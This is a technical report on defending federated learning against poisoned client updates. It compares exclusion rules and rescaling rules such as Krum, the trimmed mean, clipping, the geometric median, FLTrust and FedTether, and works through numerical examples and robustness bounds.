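# Rescaling or excluding suspicious updates in federated learning: accuracy cost and protection against model poisoning

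## Federated learning, poisoned updates and clients with unusual data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train the model on their own records and send a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server merges these changes into a shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, which proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed text are useful for training but too private to collect. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating of small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank. Medical federations are much smaller, with two to six institutions in each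 of the seven real healthcare datasets of the FLamby benchmark.

In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check where an update came from, and a client can send it anything. Defences either exclude suspicious updates or rescale them to reduce their effect. Both must rely on the updates alone, and an honest client with unusual data can look much like an attacker.

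### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, a long vector of parameters $w_t$, and sends it to a random selection of clients. Client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and ends up with a local model $w^k$. Its update is the difference between the two, $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$. The server then averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples, and adds the result to the global model:

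$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

McMahan and colleagues wrote this as an average of the local models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. They called it Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. In this report, "plain averaging" means this rule, with or without the weights. In many papers on defences, the clients send a gradient or a running average of gradients instead of the difference after several training steps, but the server's problem is the same.

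Suppose five hospitals with equal amounts of data train a model that has a single parameter. Four of them send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The fifth is compromised and sends −10. The mean is −1.2, so the model moves further backwards than the four honest hospitals alone would have moved it forwards. Had the fifth sent −100, the mean would have been −19.2. Because the mean does not limit the influence of large updates, one corrupted hospital can push the model arbitrarily far, as Malkani (2026) points out in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*

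The same thing happens in full-sized models. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with ten clients, three of which sent large random noise. Plain averaging finished at 9.4% accuracy, about the same as random guessing. Several other aggregation rules reached about 72% under the same attack.

### What an attacker can send

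Papers in this field call a client Byzantine if it departs from the protocol, whether through malice or a broken sensor. The usual threat model assumes a strong attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) allows a fixed minority of clients to send any vector, collude, and even know the state of every other client. The server is honest but cannot see client data, and in Al-Masri's setting it also has no clean data of its own for testing a model.

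Some attacks need much less knowledge. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that attackers can use the data of the clients they control to estimate how honest updates vary, provided all clients hold similar data. A client can also gain influence by overstating its number of examples, without changing its update. The weights in the formula depend on the $n_k$ that clients report, and Malkani assumes that hospitals report them truthfully.

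Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker alters training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker interferes directly with the learning process or the update. The server receives a vector in both cases, so tests of defences often mix the two.

The attacker's aim matters more. An untargeted attack lowers the accuracy of the whole model or keeps training from converging. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves its ordinary accuracy intact. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a particular sticker. Baruch and colleagues found untargeted attacks "not very interesting" because an operator will notice a ruined model and can block groups of clients to find the cause.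 That argument is fair when the model collapses, but less convincing when the damage is smaller and falls on one participant. In Malkani's tests on heart-disease data from four hospitals, the attack that was mildest on average still lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 percentage points when the server used a coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter separately. An operator who watched only the average could easily have missed that loss.

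Six attacks on accuracy recur in the tests of defences. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, use all of them:

- Gaussian noise puts random numbers in place of the update. They carry no information, and large ones drown the honest updates in the average.
- Sign-flipping, also called bit-flipping, reverses the attacker's honest update, so that it undoes part of what the other clients have learned.
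- Label-flipping leaves the training procedure alone but gives it false labels. The resulting update teaches the model to confuse classes.
- ALIE, named after the title of Baruch and colleagues' paper, shifts many parameters slightly while staying inside the range of honest updates. The shift is hard to see in any one round and adds up over many.
- Inner product manipulation tries to turn the aggregate against the direction in which the honest clients would move the model. (The inner product of two vectors is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.)
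- Mimic makes all attackers repeat the update of one honest client. That client then counts several times over, and the others lose influence.

ALIE and Mimic are stealthy because their updates lie within the spread of honest ones. Wang and colleagues note that they are even shorter than honest updates. Mimic copies an honest client's update, so no test of a single update could tell the copy from the original. Karimireddy and colleagues, who devised Mimic, found that it harmed robust aggregation rules only when the clients' data differed.

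Gaussian noise at the usual settings is a high-magnitude attack, far outside the honest spread. Al-Masri puts sign-flipping in the same group, but a flipped update is exactly as long as an honest one unless the attacker also enlarges it. A limit on length alone would let it through, although its direction still sets it apart. If the honest clients all send about +1, the flipped −1 lies two units from the rest. Label-flipping fits neither group well. An ordinary training run produces the update, so there is no particular reason for it to be long.

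Inner product manipulation may or may not produce an outlier, depending on its scale. *Fall of Empires* (2019) introduced the attack with the observation that an aggregate can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. Suppose one of five clients is an attacker and the honest updates average 1. If the attacker sends −0.1, the average of all five is 0.78, and training slows a little. If the attacker sends −10, the average is −1.2. Earlier experiments used a scale of one tenth. Wang and colleagues remark that at this scale the attack is not an outlier and the plain mean can handle it. In their own tests, they enlarged it until it was longer than the honest updates. Malkani used a scale of one half. Results for "inner product manipulation" from different papers can therefore concern different attacks, and a defence that does well against one may fail against another.

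### Honest clients with unusual data

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's examples look like a random draw from the common pool, and non-IID otherwise. McMahan and colleagues assumed that data on phones would be non-IID, since one person's photos and messages are not representative of everybody's. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, write that clients can differ in how often each label occurs, what the inputs look like, how inputs relate to labels, and how much data they have.

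Experiments usually split a public dataset among simulated clients so that each client has a different mix of labels. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. A single parameter, α, controls how unequal the shares are, ranging from the same mix for every client when α is very large to only one class per client as α approaches zero.

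The chance that two random examples from the same client belong to the same class illustrates the effect of α. With ten classes and a Dirichlet parameter of α for every class, the expected chance is $(\alpha+1)/(10\alpha+1)$, which is 10% for very large α, 25% at α = 0.5 and 55% at α = 0.1.

The meaning of α varies between papers. Hsu and colleagues draw a mix of classes for each client and divide α over the ten classes, so at α = 0.5 two random examples from the same client have a 70% chance of sharing a class. Other papers split each class among the clients, including *FedAgain* (2026), a study of kidney-stone recognition that uses α = 0.5. Under that scheme, clients can also end up with different amounts of data. Within any one paper, a smaller α means more unequal data, but comparisons between papers are rough.

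Differences between clients' data can lower a model's accuracy without any attacker, so poor accuracy does not prove an attack. Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 over 100 clients, and in the most skewed settings plain averaging reached 30.1% accuracy. Adding momentum on the server, a running accumulation of past updates, raised this to 76.9%. *OmniMed-FL* (Debnath, Saha and Misra, 2026) simulated five hospitals that classify chest X-rays with synthetic clinical notes. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here counts all five conditions equally, was 0.66 with more skewed data (α = 0.1) and above 0.81 with less skewed data (α = 1). The study used only two random seeds, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

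Suppose only one hospital in a federation treats a certain rare disease. The shared model cannot yet recognise the disease, so training at this hospital changes the relevant parameters a great deal. Training at the other hospitals, where the disease never occurs, does not push the model towards predicting it. The first hospital's update is therefore far from all the others, and it is the only one that contains information about the disease. Fed-ISIC2019, a FLamby dataset of skin images from six centres, comes close to this case, because several centres have no examples of some rare lesion classes.

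Rules that follow the majority do badly when clients' data differ. In a minimal example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of clients hold the values +1 and −1 in turn. The mean is about 0, but the median is +1 or −1 because no client holds a value near the mean. They also trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, all honest, on data in which each class was rarer than the one before. With the data split unequally, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The classifier trained with the median had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

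Malkani's measurements on real hospital data are more mixed. In the heart-disease federation, the Swiss hospital, with 30 training patients, sent the most distant updates, and the unweighted median gave it about half the influence of an equal share. Average accuracy did not suffer, at 72.8% against 70.9% for unweighted plain averaging. On the skin images, the outlier was the largest centre, with more than half of all the training data. The median halved its influence too, and accuracy averaged over the lesion classes fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. Unusual clients can therefore be large, and reducing their influence harms accuracy most when the other clients' data cannot make up for theirs. The experiments used simple linear models in federations of four and six hospitals, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems.

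In a small example comparing exclusion with rescaling, each update has two coordinates, the first for common diseases and the second for the rare one. Four hospitals send (1, 0). The fifth client is either the rare-disease hospital, which sends (0, 10), or an attacker, who sends (−10, 0). The table gives the average that the server would apply.

| Fifth client | Plain averaging | Fifth update excluded | Fifth update shortened to length 1 |
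|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease hospital | (0.8, 2.0) | (1.0, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Attacker | (−1.2, 0) | (1.0, 0) | (0.6, 0) |

Exclusion removes the attack completely, but it also removes what the hospital's update would teach the model about the rare disease. Shortening keeps a tenth of the hospital's contribution in every round, but it also keeps a tenth of the attack, which in this example slows progress on the common diseases by 40% compared with exclusion. A stealthy attack makes the choice harder. Shortening does not weaken a malicious update that has length 1 or less, and a rule that excludes the most distant client may exclude the rare-disease hospital and keep the attacker.

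## Rules that rescale an update and rules that exclude it

The hospital example compared one way of excluding an update with one way of shortening it. Published rules differ in how the server spots a suspicious update and in what it does with the influence it takes from that update. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 17 defences includes the main rules described here, except FedTether, which is newer.

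In the formulas, $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ are the updates that reach the server in one round, and $\|\Delta_i\|$ is the length of update $i$. The letter $n$ now counts updates instead of training examples, $f$ of the updates come from attackers, and all clients have equal weight unless the text says otherwise. Five updates with two coordinates each serve as a test case:

- A = (1, 0.5), B = (1, −0.5) and C = (1, 0) come from honest clients with similar data.
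- D = (0, 2) comes from an honest client with rare data, which affects mainly the second coordinate.
- E = (−10, 0) comes from an attacker.

A server that knew E was malicious would average the other four and get (0.75, 0.5), the honest mean. Plain averaging gives (−1.4, 0.4), which is 2.15 away from the honest mean. Every other rule can be measured by the same distance, and smaller is better.

### Excluding whole updates or single coordinates

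Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed Krum, whose name comes from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates. It then gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2 ,\qquad N_i=\text{the } n-f-2 \text{ updates nearest to } \Delta_i .$$

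The server uses the update with the lowest score as the aggregate and discards the others. This rule needs an upper limit $f$ on the number of attackers, and the number of clients $n$ must be greater than $2f+2$. It also compares every pair of updates, which takes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 clients.

Blanchard and colleagues compute each update's score from only its near neighbours, because two attackers could exploit a score that included all the updates. The rule would then select the update closest to the overall average, so one attacker could send a huge vector to drag the average far away, and the other could send a vector lying exactly on the displaced average.

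With five updates and one attacker, each score covers an update's two nearest neighbours. C scores 0.5, A and B score 1.25, D scores 8.25 and E scores 225. Krum returns C, which is 0.56 from the honest mean. The attack has no effect on the result, but Krum also discards three of the four honest updates.

Multi-Krum wastes less by averaging $m$ updates. Blanchard and colleagues originally picked them one at a time, removing each winner and scoring the rest again. In the version that Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, the server computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest:

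$$\text{Multi-Krum}=\frac1m\sum_{i\in S_m}\Delta_i ,\qquad S_m=\text{the } m \text{ updates with the lowest scores}.$$

They report that practitioners generally prefer it to Krum, although nobody had proved it robust before their work. In the example, $m=4$ removes only E and gives the honest mean exactly. With $m=3$, the server also drops D, and the distance is 0.56 again. The best setting is $m=n-f$, which the server can choose only if it knows $f$.

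Krum's result also depends on how many neighbours each score counts. Bareilles and colleagues count one more. With their count, Krum returns A instead of C, because A lies nearer to D, and the distance falls from 0.56 to 0.25.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean work on one parameter at a time. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, write coordinate $j$ of the median as

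$$[\text{median}]_j=\mathrm{median}\big([\Delta_1]_j,\dots,[\Delta_n]_j\big).$$

For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values of each coordinate, removes a fraction $\beta$ at each end and averages the rest:

$$[\text{trimmed mean}]_j=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x\in U_j}x ,\qquad U_j=\text{the values left after trimming coordinate } j .$$

The fraction $\beta$ must be at least the share of attackers, or some malicious values can remain at one end. The median has no such setting and requires only that most clients be honest.

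In the example, the median is (1, 0), which is 0.56 from the honest mean. Trimming one value at each end gives a mean of (0.67, 0.17), which is 0.34 from the honest mean. On the first coordinate, the server discards E's −10 and one of the three ones but keeps D's 0, which carries no useful information for the model. On the second, it discards B's −0.5 and D's 2, the only trace of the rare data. The attacker's 0 on the second coordinate stays in the average but does no harm in this case.

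Adding more clients would not remove this bias. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, consider honest values with density $3x^{-4}$ for $x\ge 1$, where large values are rare but raise the mean. The mean is 1.5 and the median about 1.26, and this gap remains even with infinitely many honest clients and no attacker.

### Shrinking updates toward zero

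Norm clipping leaves an update's direction alone and limits its length to a threshold $M$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{M}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right).$$

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) studied norm clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* as a defence against attackers who multiply their update by a large factor so that it survives the averaging. After clipping, no client can contribute more than $M/n$ to the aggregate, where $M$ is the clipping threshold and $n$ is the number of clients averaged. The server has to choose $M$, but it does not have to know how many attackers there are or compare clients with one another.

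A fixed threshold is hard to set once for a whole training run, because honest updates become shorter as the model converges. A threshold that suits the first rounds may then be too generous later. *FLAME* (2021), a defence against backdoors, recalculates the threshold in every round as the median length of all the updates:

$$M_t=\mathrm{median}\big(\|\Delta_1\|,\dots,\|\Delta_n\|\big).$$

As long as most clients are honest, attackers cannot push this median outside the range of honest lengths. But nearly half of all updates exceed the median by definition, so a server that clips every update at this threshold shortens many honest updates in every round, even without an attacker. In FLAME, the server clips updates after a filter has excluded some of them. Another variant, adaptive robust clipping, sets the threshold from the ranked lengths.

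The lengths in the example are 1.12 for A and B, 1 for C, 2 for D and 10 for E. The median is 1.12, so D becomes (0, 1.12) and E becomes (−1.12, 0). The aggregate is (0.38, 0.22), at a distance of 0.46.

Most of this error is in length. The clipped aggregate is about half as long as the honest mean but points within three degrees of its direction. The close match in direction is partly luck, because E's pull on the first coordinate offsets the shortening of D on the second. Distance from the honest mean does not distinguish a short step from a step in the wrong direction, although a short step does less harm because later rounds can continue it.

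Sun and colleagues also considered norm thresholding, in which the server ignores any update longer than $M$. They treat it as equivalent to clipping, on the assumption that the attacker knows $M$ and never exceeds it. That holds for the attacker but not for honest clients with long updates, which thresholding removes and clipping merely shortens. The comparison also changes when the attacker does exceed the threshold, as E does here:

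| Threshold $M$ | Distance if the server ignores longer updates | Distance if it clips them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 (median length) | 0.56, because it loses D and E | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0, because it loses only E | 0.76 |

Clipping is better at the lower threshold because it keeps part of D. At the higher threshold, exclusion is perfect, while clipping still lets E contribute a vector of length 3.

### Shrinking updates toward a reference

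Clipping toward zero punishes length, and honest updates can all be long when the model still has much to learn. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi therefore measure how far an update lies from a reference vector $v$ that should already be close to the honest mean. In centered clipping, the server limits each difference from $v$ to a radius $\tau$ and moves the reference by the average of the clipped differences:

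$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Delta_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_i-v\|}\right).$$

The server takes one step by default but can repeat it from the new position. The default reference is the previous round's aggregate. This is a sensible guess in the original design because clients send a running average of their gradients (momentum), which changes slowly. With $v=0$ and one step, the formula is the same as norm clipping.

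No client can move the reference by more than $\tau/n$ in a single step. This limits the damage an attacker can do, but it equally limits what an honest client with unusual data can contribute.

In the example, the reference is the coordinate-wise median (1, 0) and the radius is 1. A, B and C lie within the radius and keep their full differences. D differs from the reference by (−1, 2), which has length 2.24, so the server shortens the difference to (−0.45, 0.89). It shortens E's difference from (−11, 0) to (−1, 0). The result is (0.71, 0.18), which is 0.32 from the honest mean. A second step reduces the distance to 0.28 and a third to 0.27.

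A badly chosen radius can undo the defence. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that a very large radius gives the plain average and a very small one returns the starting reference unchanged. The radius used in the robustness proofs depends on how much honest updates vary, so a server cannot calculate it without knowing which clients are honest.

Karimireddy and colleagues nevertheless found in tests on CIFAR-10 that accuracy changed little across radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. Perhaps the attacks they used did not test the largest radius hard. Flipped or slightly shifted updates are about as long as honest ones, so a radius of 1,000 would probably clip nothing, and the server would take a plain average. An attack that sends much longer updates could easily make the same radius useless.

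### Giving suspicious updates less weight

A server can also leave the vectors as they are and give each a weight:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

When the server clips D toward zero, nothing replaces the part it removes, so the whole step becomes shorter. When it clips D toward a reference, the reference replaces that part. When it lowers D's weight, dividing by the total weight shifts D's lost influence to the other clients, including any attacker who has kept a normal weight.

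#### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^n \|z-\Delta_i\| .$$

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) bases its method, RFA, on the geometric median. RFA aggregates whole local models instead of updates, but the result is the same because each local model in a round is an update added to the same global model, and adding the same global model to every update shifts their geometric median by that model.

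The definition contains no explicit weights. They appear in the way the server computes it, a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. Starting from a first guess $z$, the server gives each update the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\max(\nu,\ \|z-\Delta_i\|)},$$

takes the weighted average as the new $z$ and repeats. Here $\alpha_i$ is the client's share of the training examples, and $\nu$ is a tiny number (one millionth in the experiments) that prevents division by zero. An update twice as far away gets half the weight. Pillutla and colleagues used three passes, because the result usually settles after three to five. The rule needs no estimate of the number of attackers, provided they hold less than half of the total weight.

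In the example, the exact geometric median is about (0.82, 0.21), which is 0.29 from the honest mean. The final weights are 35% for A, 16% for B, 42% for C, 6% for D and 1% for E, compared with 20% each in a plain average. D keeps some influence but loses more than two thirds of it. A server that started from the plain average and stopped after three passes would get (0.67, 0.34), which is 0.18 from the honest mean. The unfinished calculation is closer here because it has not moved all the way to the cluster of A, B and C.

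#### FLTrust

The rules so far judge clients only by what the clients themselves send. In *FLTrust* (2020), Cao, Fang and colleagues give the server a small clean dataset of its own, typically about 100 examples. In every round the server trains on this "root dataset" just as a client would and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It then scores each client's update by the cosine of the angle between the two, replacing negative values with zero:

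$$t_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_i,\Delta_0\rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right).$$

The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Next, the server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and averages them with the scores as weights:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_{i=1}^n t_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i .$$

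The server does not need to know how many attackers there are, and they need not be a minority. The protection depends on the root dataset being clean and reasonably representative. The server uses its own update only for comparison and does not include it in the average.

FLTrust's rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues justify this with the intuition that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, whose influence should grow. That is doubtful for stealthy attacks, since ALIE and Mimic updates can be shorter than honest ones. Lengthening such an update would increase its influence if it still points in broadly the same direction as the server's update.

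Suppose the server's update in the example is (1, 0). A and B score 0.89, and C scores 1. E points the opposite way and correctly scores zero. D also scores zero, because it is at a right angle to the server's update. The aggregate is (0.93, 0), which is 0.53 from the honest mean and includes nothing from the rare data. A small overlap with the common task would help D only slightly. If D were (0.5, 2), its score would be 0.24, and the second coordinate of the aggregate would be 0.08, compared with 0.5 in the honest mean.

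#### FedTether

FedTether, Al-Masri's method, is meant to avoid constantly interfering with honest clients. Clipping and the geometric median change the average to some degree in nearly every round, whereas FedTether changes weights only if an update is clearly anomalous.

First the server computes the coordinate-wise median $m$ of the updates and each update's squared distance from it, $e_i=\|\Delta_i-m\|^2$. It then needs to know which distances are normal for this round. The median of the $e_i$ gives a typical value, and the median absolute deviation gives their spread:

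$$\text{MAD}=1.4826\cdot\mathrm{median}\big(|e_i-\mathrm{median}(e)|\big),\qquad s=\max\big(\text{MAD},\ \rho\,\mathrm{median}(e)\big)+\varepsilon .$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The term with $\rho$ keeps the scale $s$ from collapsing when there are only a few clients, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. From these the server computes a standardised score and a weight factor:

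$$z_i=\frac{e_i-\mathrm{median}(e)}{s},\qquad \gamma_i=\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\max(0,\ z_i-c)\big).$$

Finally, it multiplies each client's share of the training examples by $\gamma_i$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Al-Masri uses $\rho=0.5$, $c=3$ and $\beta=2$ throughout, and also a variant in which $\beta$ rises with the largest score of the round. The constant $c$ is the width of a "dead zone", so any update with a score up to 3 keeps its full weight. If every update falls in this zone, the result is exactly the FedAvg average.

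For the five updates, the rule gives squared distances of 0.25 for A and B, 0 for C, 5 for D and 121 for E. The scale is 0.37, so D's score is 12.8, far outside the dead zone, and its weight factor is about $3\times10^{-9}$. E's factor is about $10^{-280}$. The aggregate is effectively (1, 0), which is 0.56 from the honest mean, as if the server had excluded both D and E.

Without E, D still scores about 10, and its weight factor is below one in a million. FedTether matches plain averaging only when every honest client stays inside the dead zone, so it can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. This example is unfavorable to the rule because A, B and C are so alike that the normal spread looks small. If every client were a little unusual, D might well stay inside the dead zone.

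An attacker can also exploit the dead zone. If E sent (−0.16, 0) instead of (−10, 0), its score would be just under 3 and it would keep full weight, while D would still have almost none. Al-Masri argues that such an attack can do only limited harm, because the malicious update is no farther from the median than an atypical honest client's. This argument applies to a lone attacker, and Al-Masri leaves open what happens when several collude to move the median.

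### Where exclusion and rescaling overlap

FLTrust and FedTether count as rescaling rules because they assign continuous weights to updates. However, FLTrust excludes every update at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the server's, and FedTether gives a clear outlier a weight of effectively zero. Trimmed mean, an exclusion rule, often keeps most coordinates of a suspicious update. Zhang and colleagues instead divide defences into robust aggregation and outlier detection. They place Krum, which discards all updates but one, under robust aggregation, and discuss centered clipping, which discards none, under outlier detection.

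It is more useful to compare how much a client can pull the aggregate as its update moves away from the others. In a plain average, the pull grows in proportion to the distance, without limit. In centered clipping, it grows up to the radius and then stays constant, so D and E pull equally hard once both are beyond it. Wang and colleagues show that repeating the clipping step until the result settles amounts to minimising the Huber loss. In the geometric median, every client pulls equally hard at any distance.

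In all these rules, a distant update keeps some influence because its weight falls no faster than its distance grows. If the weight falls faster, the update's influence declines with distance and eventually vanishes. FedTether's exponential weight has this effect outside the dead zone, and so does the truncated-quadratic loss that Wang and colleagues propose in place of Huber's. For distant updates, such rules behave like exclusion, so they share its advantage against E and its disadvantage for D.

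The rules also differ in the information they require. Some of it, such as the number of attackers or a clean dataset, may simply not be available:

| Rule | Reference | What the server must know or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Nearest neighbours of each update | Number of attackers; for Multi-Krum also how many updates to keep |
| Trimmed mean | Other clients' values for the same parameter | Fraction to trim, at least the share of attackers |
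| Coordinate-wise median | Middle value of each parameter | Nothing, given an honest majority |
| Norm clipping, fixed threshold | Zero | Threshold |
| Norm clipping, median threshold | Zero | Nothing, given an honest majority |
| Centered clipping | Last aggregate by default | Radius and number of steps |
| Geometric median (RFA) | The aggregate itself, found by repetition | Number of passes and a smoothing constant, given an honest majority |
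| FLTrust | The server's own update | Small, clean dataset |
| FedTether | Coordinate-wise median | Width of the dead zone, sharpness and minimum scale, given an honest majority |

Zhang and colleagues also list the kind of data each rule assumes. Of the rules in this table that they cover, they list only norm clipping and FLTrust as suited to non-IID data. The list reflects what the designers intended, so FLTrust can still exclude an honest client with unusual data, as the example shows.

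### Results for the five updates

| Rule | Aggregate | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (−1.40, 0.40) | 2.15 |
| Excluding only E (Multi-Krum, $m=4$) | (0.75, 0.50) | 0 |
| Excluding D and E (Multi-Krum, $m=3$) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.56 |
| Krum | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.56 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.56 |
| Trimmed mean, one value per side | (0.67, 0.17) | 0.34 |
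| Norm clipping at the median length | (0.38, 0.22) | 0.46 |
| Centered clipping from the median, radius 1, one step | (0.71, 0.18) | 0.32 |
| Geometric median | (0.82, 0.21) | 0.29 |
| FLTrust, server update (1, 0) | (0.93, 0.00) | 0.53 |
| FedTether | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.56 |

If the server can tell D from E, exclusion works best because it removes the attacker and keeps every other client. If the server cannot tell them apart and removes both, exclusion does worse than either form of clipping or the geometric median, all of which keep part of D's contribution. Rescaling alone is not enough to protect D, however. FedTether rescales updates but gives the same result as excluding both clients, and FLTrust comes close to that result.

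The ranking of the rules depends on the update the attacker sends, so one example is not enough to establish it. Suppose the attacker, E, sends (0, −1.9), almost the mirror image of D. E is now slightly closer to the other clients than D is, so Multi-Krum with $m=4$ drops D and keeps E. The distance between Multi-Krum's result and the honest mean rises from 0 to 0.98, about twice the 0.50 of plain averaging. Norm clipping at the median length gives 0.52, and centered clipping with the same settings as before gives 0.50, so neither improves on plain averaging.

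## What proofs show about the error each rule leaves

Unlike a worked example, which covers one attack, a proof can cover every update an attacker might send. Most recent proofs use (f, κ)-robustness, a measure that *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It compares the error of the aggregate with how much the honest updates differ from one another.

### The definition of (f, κ)-robustness

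As before, $f$ of the $n$ updates come from attackers. Let $S$ be any group of $n-f$ clients and $\bar\Delta_S$ the mean of their updates. An aggregation rule $F$ is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible updates and every such group,

$$\|F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)-\bar\Delta_S\|^2\ \le\ \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_S\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the group, meaning the average squared distance of its members from their mean. A smaller κ gives a stronger guarantee. The inequality must hold for every group of $n-f$ clients because any of them could be the honest one.

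In the five-update example, the honest updates A to D have a variance of 1.06. Krum's aggregate is 0.56 from the honest mean, so its squared error is 0.31, or 0.29 times the variance. For plain averaging, the ratio is 4.4. But κ has to cover the worst case, and no finite κ does so for plain averaging, because an attacker can increase the ratio without limit. For example, sending (−1000, 0) instead of (−10, 0) makes it thousands of times larger.

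The size of κ matters for the finished model too. Suppose that clients send gradients, which give the slope of their loss at the current model, and that the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds $G^2$. Allouah and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds with an (f, κ)-robust rule, the server can pick a model $\hat\theta$ with

$$\|\nabla \mathcal L_H(\hat\theta)\|^2\ \le\ 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(\mathcal L_H(\theta_0)-\mathcal L^*)}{T}.$$

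Here $\mathcal L_H$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $\theta_0$ the starting model, $\mathcal L^*$ a lower limit on the loss and $L$ a limit on how fast its slope can change. The left-hand side is zero when no small change to the model would lower the honest clients' average loss. Longer training shrinks the second term but does not change $4\kappa G^2$. This remaining error grows with $\kappa$ and with the differences between the honest clients' data.

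### Error that no rule can avoid

Allouah and colleagues also prove that κ can never be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$. In their argument, each client sends a single number. Suppose four clients send 0, one sends 1, and exactly one of the five is an attacker.

If the client that sent 1 is the attacker, the honest updates are all 0 and their variance is zero. The rule must return exactly 0, because the allowed error, κ times the variance, is also zero. But the 1 could also come from an honest client with rare data, and the attacker could be one of the clients that sent 0. In that case the honest mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must return 0 again, which now has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance.

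With δ for the share of attackers, $f/n$, the lower bound becomes

$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{f}{n-2f}=\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

This is 0.125 with 10% attackers. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists the values for larger shares: 0.33 at 20%, 0.75 at 30% and 2 at 40%. No guarantee is possible at 50%. A similar limit applies to the whole of training. Every method leaves an error of at least order $\delta G^2$ on some problems, however many rounds it runs.

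The bound gets worse when the server prepares for more attackers than there are. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that a rule able to withstand $\hat f$ attackers when only $f$ are present has $\kappa\ge\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. With ten clients and one attacker, the lower bound is 0.5 if the server allows for three attackers, compared with 0.125 if it allows for one. As before, this is because a rule that must ignore any three outliers will ignore them even when they are honest.

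### The original guarantee for centered clipping

In centered clipping, a smaller radius τ limits the attackers, who together can move the reference by at most $\delta\tau$, but it also shortens more honest updates. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) shows that the amount clipping removes from an honest update is at most the update's squared distance from the reference, divided by τ. If the reference is about as close to the honest mean as a typical honest update is, the average amount removed is on the order of $V/\tau$, where $V$ is the honest variance.

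The two errors balance when $\tau^2$ is of the order of $V/\delta$, so the radius should be wider when attackers are rarer. With this radius, the squared error is of the order of $\delta V$.

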